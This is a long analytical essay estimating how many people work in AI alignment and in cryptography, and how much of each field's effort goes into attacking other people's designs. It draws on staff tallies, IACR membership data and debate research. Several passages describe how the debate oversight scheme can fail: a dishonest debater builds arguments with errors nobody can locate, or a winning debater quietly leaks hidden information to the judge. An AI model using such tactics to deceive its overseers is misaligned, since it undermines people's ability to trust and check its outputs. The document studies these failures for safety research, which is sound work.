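# How many people work on AI alignment and on cryptography, and how many in each field attack other people's schemes

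## What is being counted, and why the number of attackers matters

Cryptography is the design and study of methods that keep information secret or authentic against an adversary. AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People in both fields propose designs meant to be safe in some stated sense, but a design can look sound to the people who made it and still fail. Cryptographers have therefore long given a design little credit until other people have spent years trying to break it. How much of this scrutiny a field can supply depends on how many competent people work in it and how much of their time they spend attacking each other's work.

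A *scheme* is a specific proposal, such as a cipher, a signature method or an alignment technique, for which someone claims a security or safety property. An *attack* is work whose main result is that someone else's scheme fails or is weaker than claimed.

### What it means to break a cipher

The simplest kind of scheme is a private-key cipher. According to the National Academies' *Introduction to Encryption* (2022), the sender runs an algorithm on the message and a secret key, and the recipient uses the same key to reverse the process. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A sound design stays secure even if the attacker knows the algorithm, because its security depends entirely on the key.

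An attacker can always try every key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a billion computers each testing a billion keys a second would need 10.8 trillion years to try them all. Cryptanalysts, the cryptographers who try to break schemes, look for something faster. Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by the running time of the best known attack and express it in bits. A 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used public-key method, has a strength of only about 112 bits, because the best known way of factoring large numbers is far faster than trying every key.

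Breaks therefore come in degrees. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short value, and nobody should be able to find two messages with the same value. Researchers published the first method better than brute force for finding such a pair in 2005, but didn't produce one until 2017. Both results count as attacks. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) discusses a case at the other extreme, in which researchers recovered the secret key from the authentication function of a protocol for electricity grids. Their basic method needed 13 queries to a device holding the key. A refined version needed 4 queries and about 2²⁵ (34 million) simple operations, which a laptop can do easily.

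### Why the designer's own confidence counts for little

In a memo to amateur cipher designers in *Crypto-Gram*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) wrote that anyone can create an algorithm that he himself can't break, but it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. The writer Cory Doctorow named this "Schneier's law" in 2004, though Schneier traces the idea in *Schneier's Law* back through the historian David Kahn to Charles Babbage in 1864.

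If I miss a weakness while designing a cipher, I will probably miss it again while checking the cipher, so my failure to find one is as much evidence of my limits as of the cipher's strength. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, on a scheme he invented in college and thought no government could crack. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking. Repairing a broken design doesn't help much. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier recalls a client with no cryptographic training whose algorithm Schneier's firm broke in a day. The client fixed it and sent it back, and the firm broke the new version in two days.

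Professional designers do better than this, and often prove that breaking their scheme would require solving a well-studied mathematical problem. But nobody can guarantee that the problem is hard, so, according to the National Academies, confidence still depends on continuous public analysis by other researchers. The same reasoning should apply wherever designers have to imagine for themselves how their design could fail, and alignment looks like such a case.

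### What an alignment proposal is, and how people attack one

*Debate* is a well-known proposal for training AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, *AI safety via debate*, 2018). Two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Irving and colleagues hope that lies will lose because the opponent gains by exposing them. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they state that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

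They offered a theorem and a small experiment as support. The theorem concerns an idealised debate in which the judge is a fast but limited algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. With perfect play, such a debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE (roughly, any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes), whereas a judge who only checks a single answer can settle only questions in the smaller class NP. The experiment used images of handwritten digits. A weak classifier that saw only six pixels of an image was right 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

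The most direct way to attack this is with a counterexample. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people played the debate game, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Their toy example uses RSA-2048, a very large published number. The honest debater offers a valid proof that the number splits into smaller prime factors. The dishonest one picks some value X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all. One of those two steps must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, which is infeasible. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would make debate fail, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that shape. But they found they could build arguments with the same defect for all the physics questions they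 were studying, in forms much harder to tell from honest ones, and they had no fix.

Others test by experiment whether the proposal fails. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two statements about a little-known technology was true, showed them a debate between two copies of a strong model, and asked again. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The comparison condition, in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer, brought no improvement. Results were mixed when the judges were weaker AI models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. That fall is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .068), so by itself it is weak evidence of harm. One set of experiments can therefore support a proposal in one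 use and count against it in another.

An attacker can also challenge an assumption. The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano argue that if an honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) challenges the assumption that a correct verdict makes the whole exchange safe. In its mathematical model, a debater can slightly change what it reports without losing the debate, and can use those changes to feed the judge information about a hidden matter that the debate is not about. The leak in each round can be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

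### Four quantities inside one headcount

A single number for the size of a field leaves out most of what matters for this question. The best unit for the size of a field, N, is the *full-time equivalent* (FTE), which is one person's full working time for a year, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. Not all published counts use this unit. The usual figure of about 600 for technical AI safety is in FTEs (and covers interpretability, evaluations, robustness and AI security as well as alignment), while the membership of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main society of academic cryptography, is a count of people.

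Next comes the *attack share*, s: the fraction of the field's working time that goes into attacks, or the fraction of its papers where nobody knows the time. The number of attackers is then

A = N × s.

A smaller field can have more attackers than a larger one. In a hypothetical example, a field of 1,000 people with an attack share of 10% has 100 attackers, while a field of 300 with an attack share of 40% has 120. If N is in FTEs, so is A, and the first field's 100 attackers could be 100 full-time specialists or 1,000 people who each spend a tenth of their time on attacks. The formula ignores the difference in skill between these two groups, which could be large.

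Finally, attackers divide their time among the schemes awaiting scrutiny. If there are M schemes, each gets A / M attackers on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the larger field has 20 schemes and the smaller one has 60. The larger field then has 5 attackers per scheme and the smaller one has 2, so the larger field is ahead again.

In practice M is the hardest of the four to pin down. In 1998 Schneier was seeing about two new amateur ciphers a week, or roughly a hundred a year. It is unclear whether these should count as awaiting scrutiny, since cryptographers mostly ignored them because, in his words, "they don't have time to break everything". They looked instead at designs by respected colleagues, systems in wide public use and algorithms in the academic literature. They also had 15 candidates for a new American encryption standard to examine at the time. An average over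 all designs would overstate the attention an obscure one got and understate the attention a famous one got. The difference matters because a weak design can survive a short first review and then, as Schneier observes, in most cases nobody looks at it again.

The definition of an attack also excludes designers' work on their own schemes. Schneier's team spent over 1,000 hours analysing Twofish, its entry for the same standard, which is about half an FTE at 2,000 hours a year. This was serious cryptanalysis, but it is excluded from A because of Schneier's law. In alignment, it is harder to separate attacks on other people's schemes from work on one's own. Paul Christiano helped to propose debate and then co-wrote the account of its most troublesome failure. People on the same project also repaired several smaller faults, for instance by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent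 to expose inconsistencies. One small group did the design, attack and repair, so anyone estimating s for alignment has to decide how to divide that group's time.

### An hour of attack may settle less in alignment

Knowing all four quantities exactly would not remove the main limit of the comparison. A cipher comes with a precise claim. If its designers say that it has 128 bits of security, an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps refutes that claim, and other cryptographers can check the attack. Failed attacks are also informative. After years of public effort, the best known attacks on AES, the American standard that came out of that competition, are no faster on an ordinary computer than trying every key.

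Many alignment proposals make no claim of that kind. Debate, for example, relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which has no number in it and does not specify the judge, the debaters or the questions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether this holds for anything beyond easily checked statements, and experiments since have given mixed results. In the earlier work that Carro and colleagues review, short debates failed to help judges on a reading-comprehension test. Debate did beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but without a hidden text it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a favourable result on the narrower question of whether a weak judge can grade a stronger model's visible answer. A supporter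 of debate can respond to any bad result by saying that the judge was too weak or the debate too short, and a sceptic can discount the good results on similar grounds. Each experiment ought to change our opinion somewhat, but it is hard to see how any single one could settle the question, as one pair of colliding messages did when it showed that SHA-1 was broken.

The contrast is one of degree, and there are exceptions on both sides. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of unfindable errors with a new form of debate and a theorem about it. The theorem holds for arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't overturn the conclusion. An early version defined stability using conditional probabilities where marginal ones were needed, which made the main theorem wrong.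 Three people found the error and fixed it. Because the claim was exact, finding the flaw showed that the theorem was false as stated. Attackers like these are hard to count, because they seem to have come from outside and become co-authors, and their attack now appears only in a footnote. The bibliography of *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) lists the paper with three authors, while the paper's July 2026 revision has six.

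Cryptographic claims are precise only about what they cover. A thief who steals the key doesn't need to break the cipher. Schneier's 1998 newsletter also describes side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from the timing or power consumption of the device that runs the algorithm. A product can therefore fail even when its cipher is as strong as promised, somewhat like a debate that reaches the right verdict but leaks something else along the way.

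So equal values of A / M in the two fields would not mean equal scrutiny. I expect alignment to get less scrutiny from each hour of work, but nobody has measured how much less, so we can't correct the figures for it.

### Earlier comparisons

No published study appears to compare both the sizes of the two fields and the share of each that works on attacks. People who count alignment researchers have usually compared them with some other group. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compares an estimated 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers with a guess of at least 100,000 people in machine learning as a whole, a ratio of about 1 to 300. The discussion under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses big technical projects instead, with some 400,000 FTEs for the Apollo programme and about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project. A chatbot with web search supplied these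 project figures, so they are rough at best. All of these comparisons cover only N, not the share of people who work on attacks.

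## Alignment researchers counted organisation by organisation

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers. People estimate the number by listing the organisations they know of, guessing how many staff each one has, and adding up the guesses. Nearly all of them have counted technical AI safety or something wider, so a figure for alignment alone requires subtracting everyone who works on other things from their totals.

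### The estimates since 2017

In 2017, the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Its later *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the 2017 number at only a few dozen full-time people. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes the figure of fewer than 100 as part of the usual case that the field is neglected, but its rough model suggests that the contribution of academics in adjacent areas is of at least the same order as the effort backed by the effective altruism movement.

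Vox put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation in 2021 gave a figure of fewer than 100. In 2022, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that there were about ten groups of about ten researchers each. By then, his organisation was estimating that 300 people worked to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. That estimate came from AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field. A reader who checked the database found several well-known researchers missing.

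Stephen McAleese published a more detailed tally later in 2022. He listed about 20 technical organisations and estimated the staff of each from web pages, publication records, LinkedIn and people who worked there. To count researchers elsewhere, he at first relied on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A reader objected that this counted some people twice, since four or five of the eight people who wrote that year's top posts were already listed under an employer. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months individually and arrived at about 80 independent researchers, academics and people on training programmes. His total was about 300 full-time equivalents in technical work and 100 in policy and other non-technical work.

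Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised the 80,000 Hours estimate from 300 to 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 and about three quarters of the people in technical work. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* gives the full calculation. For technical work, Hilton took the geometric mean of three estimates, which is about 310 FTEs. The AI Watch database gave a mean of 196 FTEs (90% interval 76 to 536). McAleese's list, with a few organisations recategorised, gave 267 (110 to 552), and an adaptation of an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech gave 580 (125 to 1,848).

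Leech's method gives a much higher count largely because it includes a share of ordinary university research, in computer science and other fields. The other two mostly count people at organisations known for safety work. Whether to include academics can alone change the count by a factor of two or more. Hilton spent about two days on this and said the rise from 300 to 400 reflected a better estimate rather than growth in the field.

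McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September, doubled the earlier technical estimate to about 600 people and estimated that about 500 more do non-technical work. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* suggests that the combined 1,100 may be too low and that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks, but it gives no breakdown. That article replaced the source of 80,000 Hours' older numbers, as Qureshi explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (2025).

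No tally of the whole field seems to have appeared in 2026, but *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, compares four companies' safety staff with their public promises. The full text, in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives a combined 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees.

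| Date | Source | Figure | Who is in it | Method | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours | under 100 | people working on how to make AI safe | – | – |
| 2020 | Vox | about 50 | full-time technical researchers | – | – |
| 2021 | a presentation | under 100 | full-time technical alignment researchers | – | – |
| 2022 | Todd | about 100 | researchers in AI safety groups | ten groups of ten | – |
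| 2022 | 80,000 Hours | 300 | everyone reducing existential risk from AI | AI Watch database | 100–1,500 |
| 2022 | McAleese | 300 | technical FTEs | list of organisations plus 80 others | low and high value for each organisation |
| January 2023 | Hilton | 400 | FTEs reducing existential risk from AI, three quarters technical | geometric mean of three tallies | 200–1,000 |
| September 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | about 600 | technical FTEs | list of 70 organisations | – |
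| 2025 | 80,000 Hours | "a few thousand" | people working on major AI risks | judgement | – |
| March 2026 | Olson | 373 | safety staff at four companies | web crawl by the firm Glass.ai | "rough" |

### How McAleese built the 2025 list

McAleese found his organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, gave him further data. For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page on its website, LinkedIn and what the group had produced, then settled on a number by what he calls an intuitive guess. Of the 70 numbers, 34 are multiples of five, which also suggests guessing.

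The first edition reports 70 organisations with 645 FTEs, of which 68 organisations and 620 FTEs were active in 2025. However, its rows add up to 649 FTEs, and three organisations, not two, have a closing date: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Alignment Research Group at New York University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which reappears among the advocacy groups. A revised edition has 629 FTEs in total and 604 at 67 active organisations. Together, these errors amount to only a few per cent.

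Errors in the large rows could change the total more. Ten of the 70 rows hold almost half of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute is the largest, with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40. If McAleese had missed a dozen groups of three people each, the total would be 36 too low, and misjudging one big laboratory could cause an error of the same size.

### Why the growth rates disagree

An increase from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of about 26% a year. The exponential curve that McAleese fitted to his 2025 data rises by only 21% a year, and his curve for the number of organisations rises by 24%.

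Part of the gap arises because McAleese's estimates for early years were too high, which makes growth look smaller. He used a single staff number for each organisation in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind enters the series in 2010 with 30 safety researchers. A reader who was around in 2015 would have guessed at most 30 people in the whole field that year, against about 50 in the new series, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The rows for 2016 add up to 108, whereas his 2022 series had fewer than 50 for the same year.

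The 26% growth rate has a different fault. It comes from comparing two different lists. The 2022 tally had about 20 technical organisations, but 40 of the organisations in the 2025 list were founded in 2022 or earlier. (The 80 "others" in the 2022 tally presumably included some of their staff.) Those 40 organisations have 406 FTEs in the 2025 list. Using that figure for 2022 gives about 400 people instead of 300, and growth since then of only about 15% a year. That must be too low, because it assumes no net hiring since 2022 at any organisation that already existed. The lists don't show where between 15% and 26% the real rate lies, or whether it is slightly above 26%.

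The starting estimate affects the growth rate even more over longer periods. 80,000 Hours says the field grew by 3000% in the eight years to 2025, which is about 54% a year. If the field had 100 people in 2017 instead of a few dozen, growth to 1,100 would be about 35% a year. Both rates include governance work.

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22% fewer than the 620 he counted. The model fell short because its fitted curve was too low in 2022, not because its growth rate of 28% a year was wrong. Working back from 484 at that rate gives about 230 for 2022, when McAleese had counted 300. Growth of 28% a year from 300 would have given 629 in 2025, though some of that close agreement is luck, given how much the list had changed.

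McAleese had used the same rate once before, when Vaipan asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had redone the count. He applied 28% a year to his 2022 total of 400, which gives about 580 people, technical and non-technical together, after a year and a half. He suspected academia had grown faster than the new organisations, in which case the true number could be much higher.

### Checking individual rows

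The list mistakenly counts Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. When a reader asked whether one number was the core team and the other included volunteers, McAleese replied that it was an error and that he would delete the duplicate. Deleting it would lower the total by 10 FTEs if 40 is the correct figure, or by 40 if 10 is correct.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group that publishes its members' names, has 10 FTEs on the list. A member of the centre called this a major undercount and estimated 18. Leech's older tally gave the centre 41 people, but a critic could find only 24 staff, including visiting fellows and assistants. Leech also counted 40 people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose research page named nine. His tally included strategy work, which may explain some of the excess.

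The companies don't publish such lists, and their rows look weakest. McAleese lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. When a reader was surprised by how small these numbers were, McAleese explained that he had read the companies' research agendas and publications and counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that the numbers could be too low, because the companies were growing fast and some staff work on safety only part of the time.

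Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese's 2025 figure of 15 safety researchers for all of OpenAI also seems low, because the company's Superalignment team alone once had about 20 people, according to Jan Leike, one of its two leaders. OpenAI announced that team in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. The departures of 2024 could explain the drop, but *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which compares the companies by their publications, describes OpenAI's safety output as better than its reputation and improving, which fits poorly with a shrinking staff.

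Glass.ai counted far more people than McAleese did. It found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, three times his number, and 373 across four companies, compared with his 85 across three. According to Mint, Olson turned to Glass.ai after the companies declined to give figures. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. It included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws). It also counted people working on problems such as preventing chatbots from worsening users' mental health, which few people would call alignment.

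So 373 should be too high as a count of technical safety researchers, yet the companies called it too low. Anthropic objected that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and said that safety is part of all its key teams. OpenAI said its teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said its team was extensive. None of them gave a number. They have an interest in appearing to employ many safety staff, and they could have settled the matter by publishing a count, so their objection deserves limited weight. It may still be partly true, because an engineer who spends half the week on safety training for a new model would appear in neither tally but is half a full-time equivalent. On this evidence, McAleese's 85 is probably too low by a factor of at least two, but the only support for a number above 373 is the companies' word.

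### People outside the list

The member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI who corrected its row also objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Many researchers work on AI safety full time in university departments, or in companies that don't use the label. Some staff at safety organisations do other work, but he expected the count to be too low overall.

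McAleese agreed, and described his total as a stand-in for the size of the field. He gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, and whom his list leaves out. He said he might add an "other" category to reduce the problem. His 2022 tally had one, with about 80 people, more than a quarter of that year's technical total. The 2025 list has no such category, although it has separate rows for a few individuals and university groups.

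The same critic noticed that Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety organisations. The technical list has one obvious Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organisations as he could, and asked for the names of others. Because he worked mainly from English-language pages, he was likely to miss groups that don't write in English. Nobody in the discussion offered a headcount for China, so the size of the gap is unknown.

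Hilton wanted to know how neglected existential risk was, so it made sense for him to leave out what he called indirect work. A commenter on his post objected that many other researchers do work technically indistinguishable from that of the people he counted. That objection matters more for a comparison with cryptography, because a count of attackers should include university researchers who study the same alignment methods without mentioning existential risk.

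McAleese's revisions give some indirect evidence of how many people he missed. A reader pointed out that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, as if he kept discovering people who had been in the field for some time. If the pattern held, the reader calculated, the 2025 total was too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese answered that the new series looked higher in early years because it gave each organisation its full staff from the start. That explains much of the change for 2016, but not why the later list has 40 organisations founded by 2022 when the earlier one had 20.

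80,000 Hours' suggestion that a few thousand people work on major AI risks supports the same conclusion, but it includes governance work, and the charity notes that not all of these people focus on power-seeking AI. If "a few thousand" means two or three thousand, and the technical share is about 55%, as in McAleese's lists, then 1,100 to 1,650 people do technical work. The number of FTEs would be lower if many of them work part-time.

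### A corrected range

Correcting the two errors that readers could document, by deleting the smaller Apart Research row and raising the Center for Human-Compatible AI to 18, changes the total from 620 to 618. The larger corrections depend on judgement, and the table below applies each one separately to the 618. Every total except the first is calculated here from McAleese's rows and the other sources.

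| Change to the list | Technical AI safety FTEs, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|
| McAleese's published total | 620 |
| One Apart Research row (40), Center for Human-Compatible AI at 18 | 618 |
| Apart Research at 10, and no staff from three programmes that mainly train or host researchers | 540 |
| Glass.ai's 373 in place of the three company rows | 906 |
| Academics added in the proportion that Leech's method implies | about 1,550 |

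The three programmes in the third line are MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which together have 48 FTEs. Leaving them out undercounts researchers, because some of those people do research. The last line uses the three technical estimates in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*. The estimate based on Leech's method was about two and a half times the average of the other two, so the table multiplies 618 by that factor. The factor is probably too large, because Leech's figures for at least two organisations were far above what their own web pages showed. But a count that included more academics and company staff could still come close to the total in the last line.

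A defensible range for technical AI safety in autumn 2025 is therefore about 550 to 1,500 FTEs. The range extends much further above the usual figure of 600 than below it because the known overcounting in the list is small, while the list may leave out whole groups of people.

Alignment researchers in the narrow sense are harder to count, because McAleese gave each organisation a single label. Excluding the rows for interpretability, evaluations, AI security and a few other subjects leaves about 370 of the 618 FTEs. More than half of those belong to organisations he labelled "miscellaneous", a category that includes work on robustness and on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Excluding that category as well leaves about 170, which is certainly too few, because the category contains all of Google DeepMind's safety researchers. Anthropic's 40 people are also excluded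 because they all count as interpretability researchers, although the company does alignment research too.

On these figures, alignment makes up 28% to 60% of technical AI safety. Applying those shares to the wider range for technical AI safety gives roughly 150 to 900 alignment FTEs. For calculations that need single numbers, the geometric midpoints are about 900 FTEs for technical AI safety and 370 for alignment.

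Both fields have probably grown since. Another year at the same rates would add 21% to 26%, and the supply of recruits has become large. One estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships during the year. Most of these programmes are short, so their participants amount to far fewer FTEs. Only MATS has a well-documented record of placing people, with 80% of its alumni from before 2025 going on to work in AI safety. But if one in ten of the 2026 fellows took a full-time technical job, the field would gain 200 to 250 people, about as many as McAleese's list includes from all the organisations founded since 2022.

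## Cryptographers counted from membership lists, conference registers and payrolls

Part of academic cryptography has a membership list, which alignment lacks. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) keeps the list and runs the field's three general conferences (Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt) and several specialist ones. The list is exact, but it mostly shows who went to a conference.

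### How people become members

Most IACR members join by attending a conference. For example, anyone who attended Crypto 2025 became a member for 2026 unless they opted out (IACR, 2025). People can also renew online for $80 a year, or $40 for students. Membership is free for people aged 65 or over who have been members for at least 20 years.

The IACR doesn't check whether its members do research. Its draft bylaws (IACR, 2025) open membership to "any person subscribing to the purposes of the IACR". Attending a conference makes someone a member for the next year, so the membership list can include company recruiters and omit professors who attended no conference and didn't renew.

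Retired members could also lengthen the list. At a meeting that September, the IACR board discussed how lifetime senior members stay on the list indefinitely because nobody reliably tells the association when they die (IACR, 2025). This hardly matters for now, since there were only nine senior members in 2019.

### Membership since 2006

*IACR Membership Meeting Eurocrypt 2012* (Preneel, 2012) gives the longest run of totals, from 2006 to 2011. Preneel, then the association's president, showed these slides in Cambridge that year. The last column of the table is calculated from his numbers and assumes that his totals include students.

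| Year | Members | Students | Student share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,283 | 249 | 19% |
| 2007 | 1,395 | 316 | 23% |
| 2008 | 1,415 | 301 | 21% |
| 2009 | 1,473 | 360 | 24% |
| 2010 | 1,556 | 384 | 25% |
| 2011 | 1,531 | 350 | 23% |

This is growth of about 3.6% a year, far slower than the 21% to 26% estimated for technical AI safety in recent years.

Membership seems to have stayed near that level until 2018. In slides about its fellowships, IACR (2018) capped new fellows at 0.5% of the membership each year, which it calculated as "at most 7". If it rounded down, 0.5% of the membership was at least 7 but less than 8, so the association had between 1,400 and 1,600 members.

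The list then grew by about half. The association's board minutes list 2,281 members in May (IACR, 2019) and a record 2,326 in August (IACR, 2019), 700 to 900 more than the 2018 estimate. Both times, the membership secretary attributed the growth to the inclusion of Real World Crypto, a yearly symposium on cryptography in deployed systems. Hardly any of the added members can have taken up cryptography that year. They already worked on it, or near it, and the association began to count them when it took on a meeting they attended.

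The latest exact membership total available here is the 2,326 of August 2019, so a current figure has to be estimated from indirect evidence such as election turnout. IACR (2022) reported 645 votes in that year's election. According to Preneel, turnout had been 20% before it rose to 30% in 2010 and 41.8% in 2011. If turnout in 2022 was between 20% and 41.8%, the association had between about 1,540 and 3,230 members, so it could have either grown or shrunk since 2019.

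The 41.8% turnout in 2011 means that about 640 people voted, almost exactly as many as in 2022. If the association still had more than 2,000 members in 2022, the extra members added almost no voters. Perhaps it has a stable core of several hundred people who care how it is run, and a larger group who came for the talks.

A 2025 survey gives a second indication. The IACR decided to send it to everyone who had been a member in the previous three years (IACR 2025), and 960 people answered. If the response rate was no higher than the 2011 election turnout, at least 2,300 people had been members at some point in those years. The number in any single year would be lower. *WTF*, a heise online article about an IACR election, mentions "thousands of members worldwide".

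A reasonable range for 2025 is 2,000 to 3,000 members. The lower end allows for some decline since 2019 and the upper end for growth of about 4% a year.

### Conference registers

Attendance figures show how far the membership total depends on people going to more than one event. In 2011 the association's seven conferences and workshops had these numbers of participants, according to Preneel:

| Event | Subject | Attendance in 2011 |
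|---|---|---|
| Crypto | general | 412 |
| Eurocrypt | general | 300 |
| Asiacrypt | general | 266 |
| CHES | cryptographic hardware and embedded systems | 317 |
| FSE | fast software encryption, mainly ciphers and hash functions | 153 |
| TCC | theory | 112 |
| PKC | public-key methods | 87 |

The sum is 1,647, about 8% more than the 1,531 members of 2011. It would be better compared with membership in 2012, because attendance in 2011 made people members for the following year, but the slides don't include 2012. Membership had not changed by more than 9% in any year since 2006, so the 2012 total was probably close to 1,531.

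If it was the same, and every member had joined by attending, each went to an average of 1.08 events. The real average was probably a little higher, because some members paid directly without attending anything. Still, most people probably went to only one IACR event a year. Anyone who skips that event drops out of the count unless they renew, so more people belong to this community over several years than are members in any one year.

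The general conferences had grown a good deal by 2019. Eurocrypt had 544 registrations, 81% more than its 2011 attendance, and Crypto had 567, an increase of 38%. Neither increase has anything to do with Real World Crypto, so part of the growth in interest was real. (Registrations and attendance are slightly different things, but few people pay and then stay away.)

Crypto 2019 also had workshops on the weekend before the main conference, with 181 people on the Saturday and 297 on the Sunday. Only 25 of the Saturday group and 31 of the Sunday group were not also attending Crypto, so adding the workshop registers to the main one would mostly count people twice.

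The evidence since then is mixed. IACR (2025) said at the Eurocrypt board meeting in May that attendance at the general conferences was increasing. But IACR (2024) had expected slightly fewer people at Crypto 2024 than the year before, and Crypto 2025 had 363 registrations on 7 August, fewer than the organisers expected. That count was not final, but Crypto 2019 had 567 on its opening day, and late registrations are unlikely to have made up the whole difference.

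A fall of a hundred at one conference is weak evidence that the field is shrinking, because attendance also depends on travel and location. Crypto has traditionally met in Santa Barbara, and the board explained the fall by growing obstacles to travel: visa difficulties, political tensions, concern about the climate and unequal funding. Even in 2019, four or five people didn't get their visas in time for Crypto, which the board thought was normal. In his part of Preneel's slides, Greg Rose, the treasurer at the time, wondered whether the workshop on public-key methods had drawn fewer people in 2011 because Taormina was less popular than Paris.

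### Comparing the list with the alignment tallies

The alignment estimates are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so the number of IACR members has to be converted to the same unit. Many members are professors who also teach, or engineers who spend part of the week on other things. If students do research full time and everyone else does it half the time, the average member counts as 0.66 FTE based on registrations at Crypto 2019, where 32% were students, or 0.73 based on early registrations in 2025, where 46% were. A range of 2,000 to 3,000 members then converts to about 1,300 to 2,200 FTEs. The half-time figure is a guess, and it is probably too high for people who attend only Real World Crypto.

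The range for technical AI safety was 550 to 1,500 FTEs, which overlaps slightly with the range for cryptography. But the counting methods make cryptography look larger by comparison, because McAleese counted only people at organisations he had found, while the IACR enrols students, visitors and anyone else who attends a conference.

If an alignment society used the IACR's membership rule, its list might be long too. The 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026 would alone make it about as long as the IACR's was in 2019. Most of them would be beginners, so the list would be a poor count of established researchers. The IACR's list calls for some of the same caution, although doctoral students in cryptography usually stay in the field for years.

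Conference registers can't show how many people work on alignment. Much of the field presents its work at the big machine learning conferences, where attendance totals in the thousands include people from every other subject. Specialist alignment workshops are often invitation-only, and attendance at those depends on whom the organisers invite and the size of the room. A difference in attendance between the largest alignment workshop and Eurocrypt would therefore reflect how the two communities hold meetings more than how large they are.

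### Cryptographers in companies

Some company cryptographers are already in the IACR's figures, including Moti Yung of Google, the keyholder in the lost-key election. Companies gave $161,000 in sponsorship to Crypto 2019, and in 2012 the association's treasurer suggested that recruiting might explain the growing support from sponsors. Firms that pay to recruit at a cryptography conference presumably employ cryptographers, but the sponsorship total isn't a measure of how many.

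The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has no separate category for cryptographers, so its employment statistics can't be used to count them. Depending on the job, they may appear among mathematicians, information security analysts or software developers. Job titles would also be a poor guide, because many engineers work with cryptography every day by putting published methods into products. They may find serious errors in the code, but most neither design new schemes nor look for mathematical weaknesses in existing ones.

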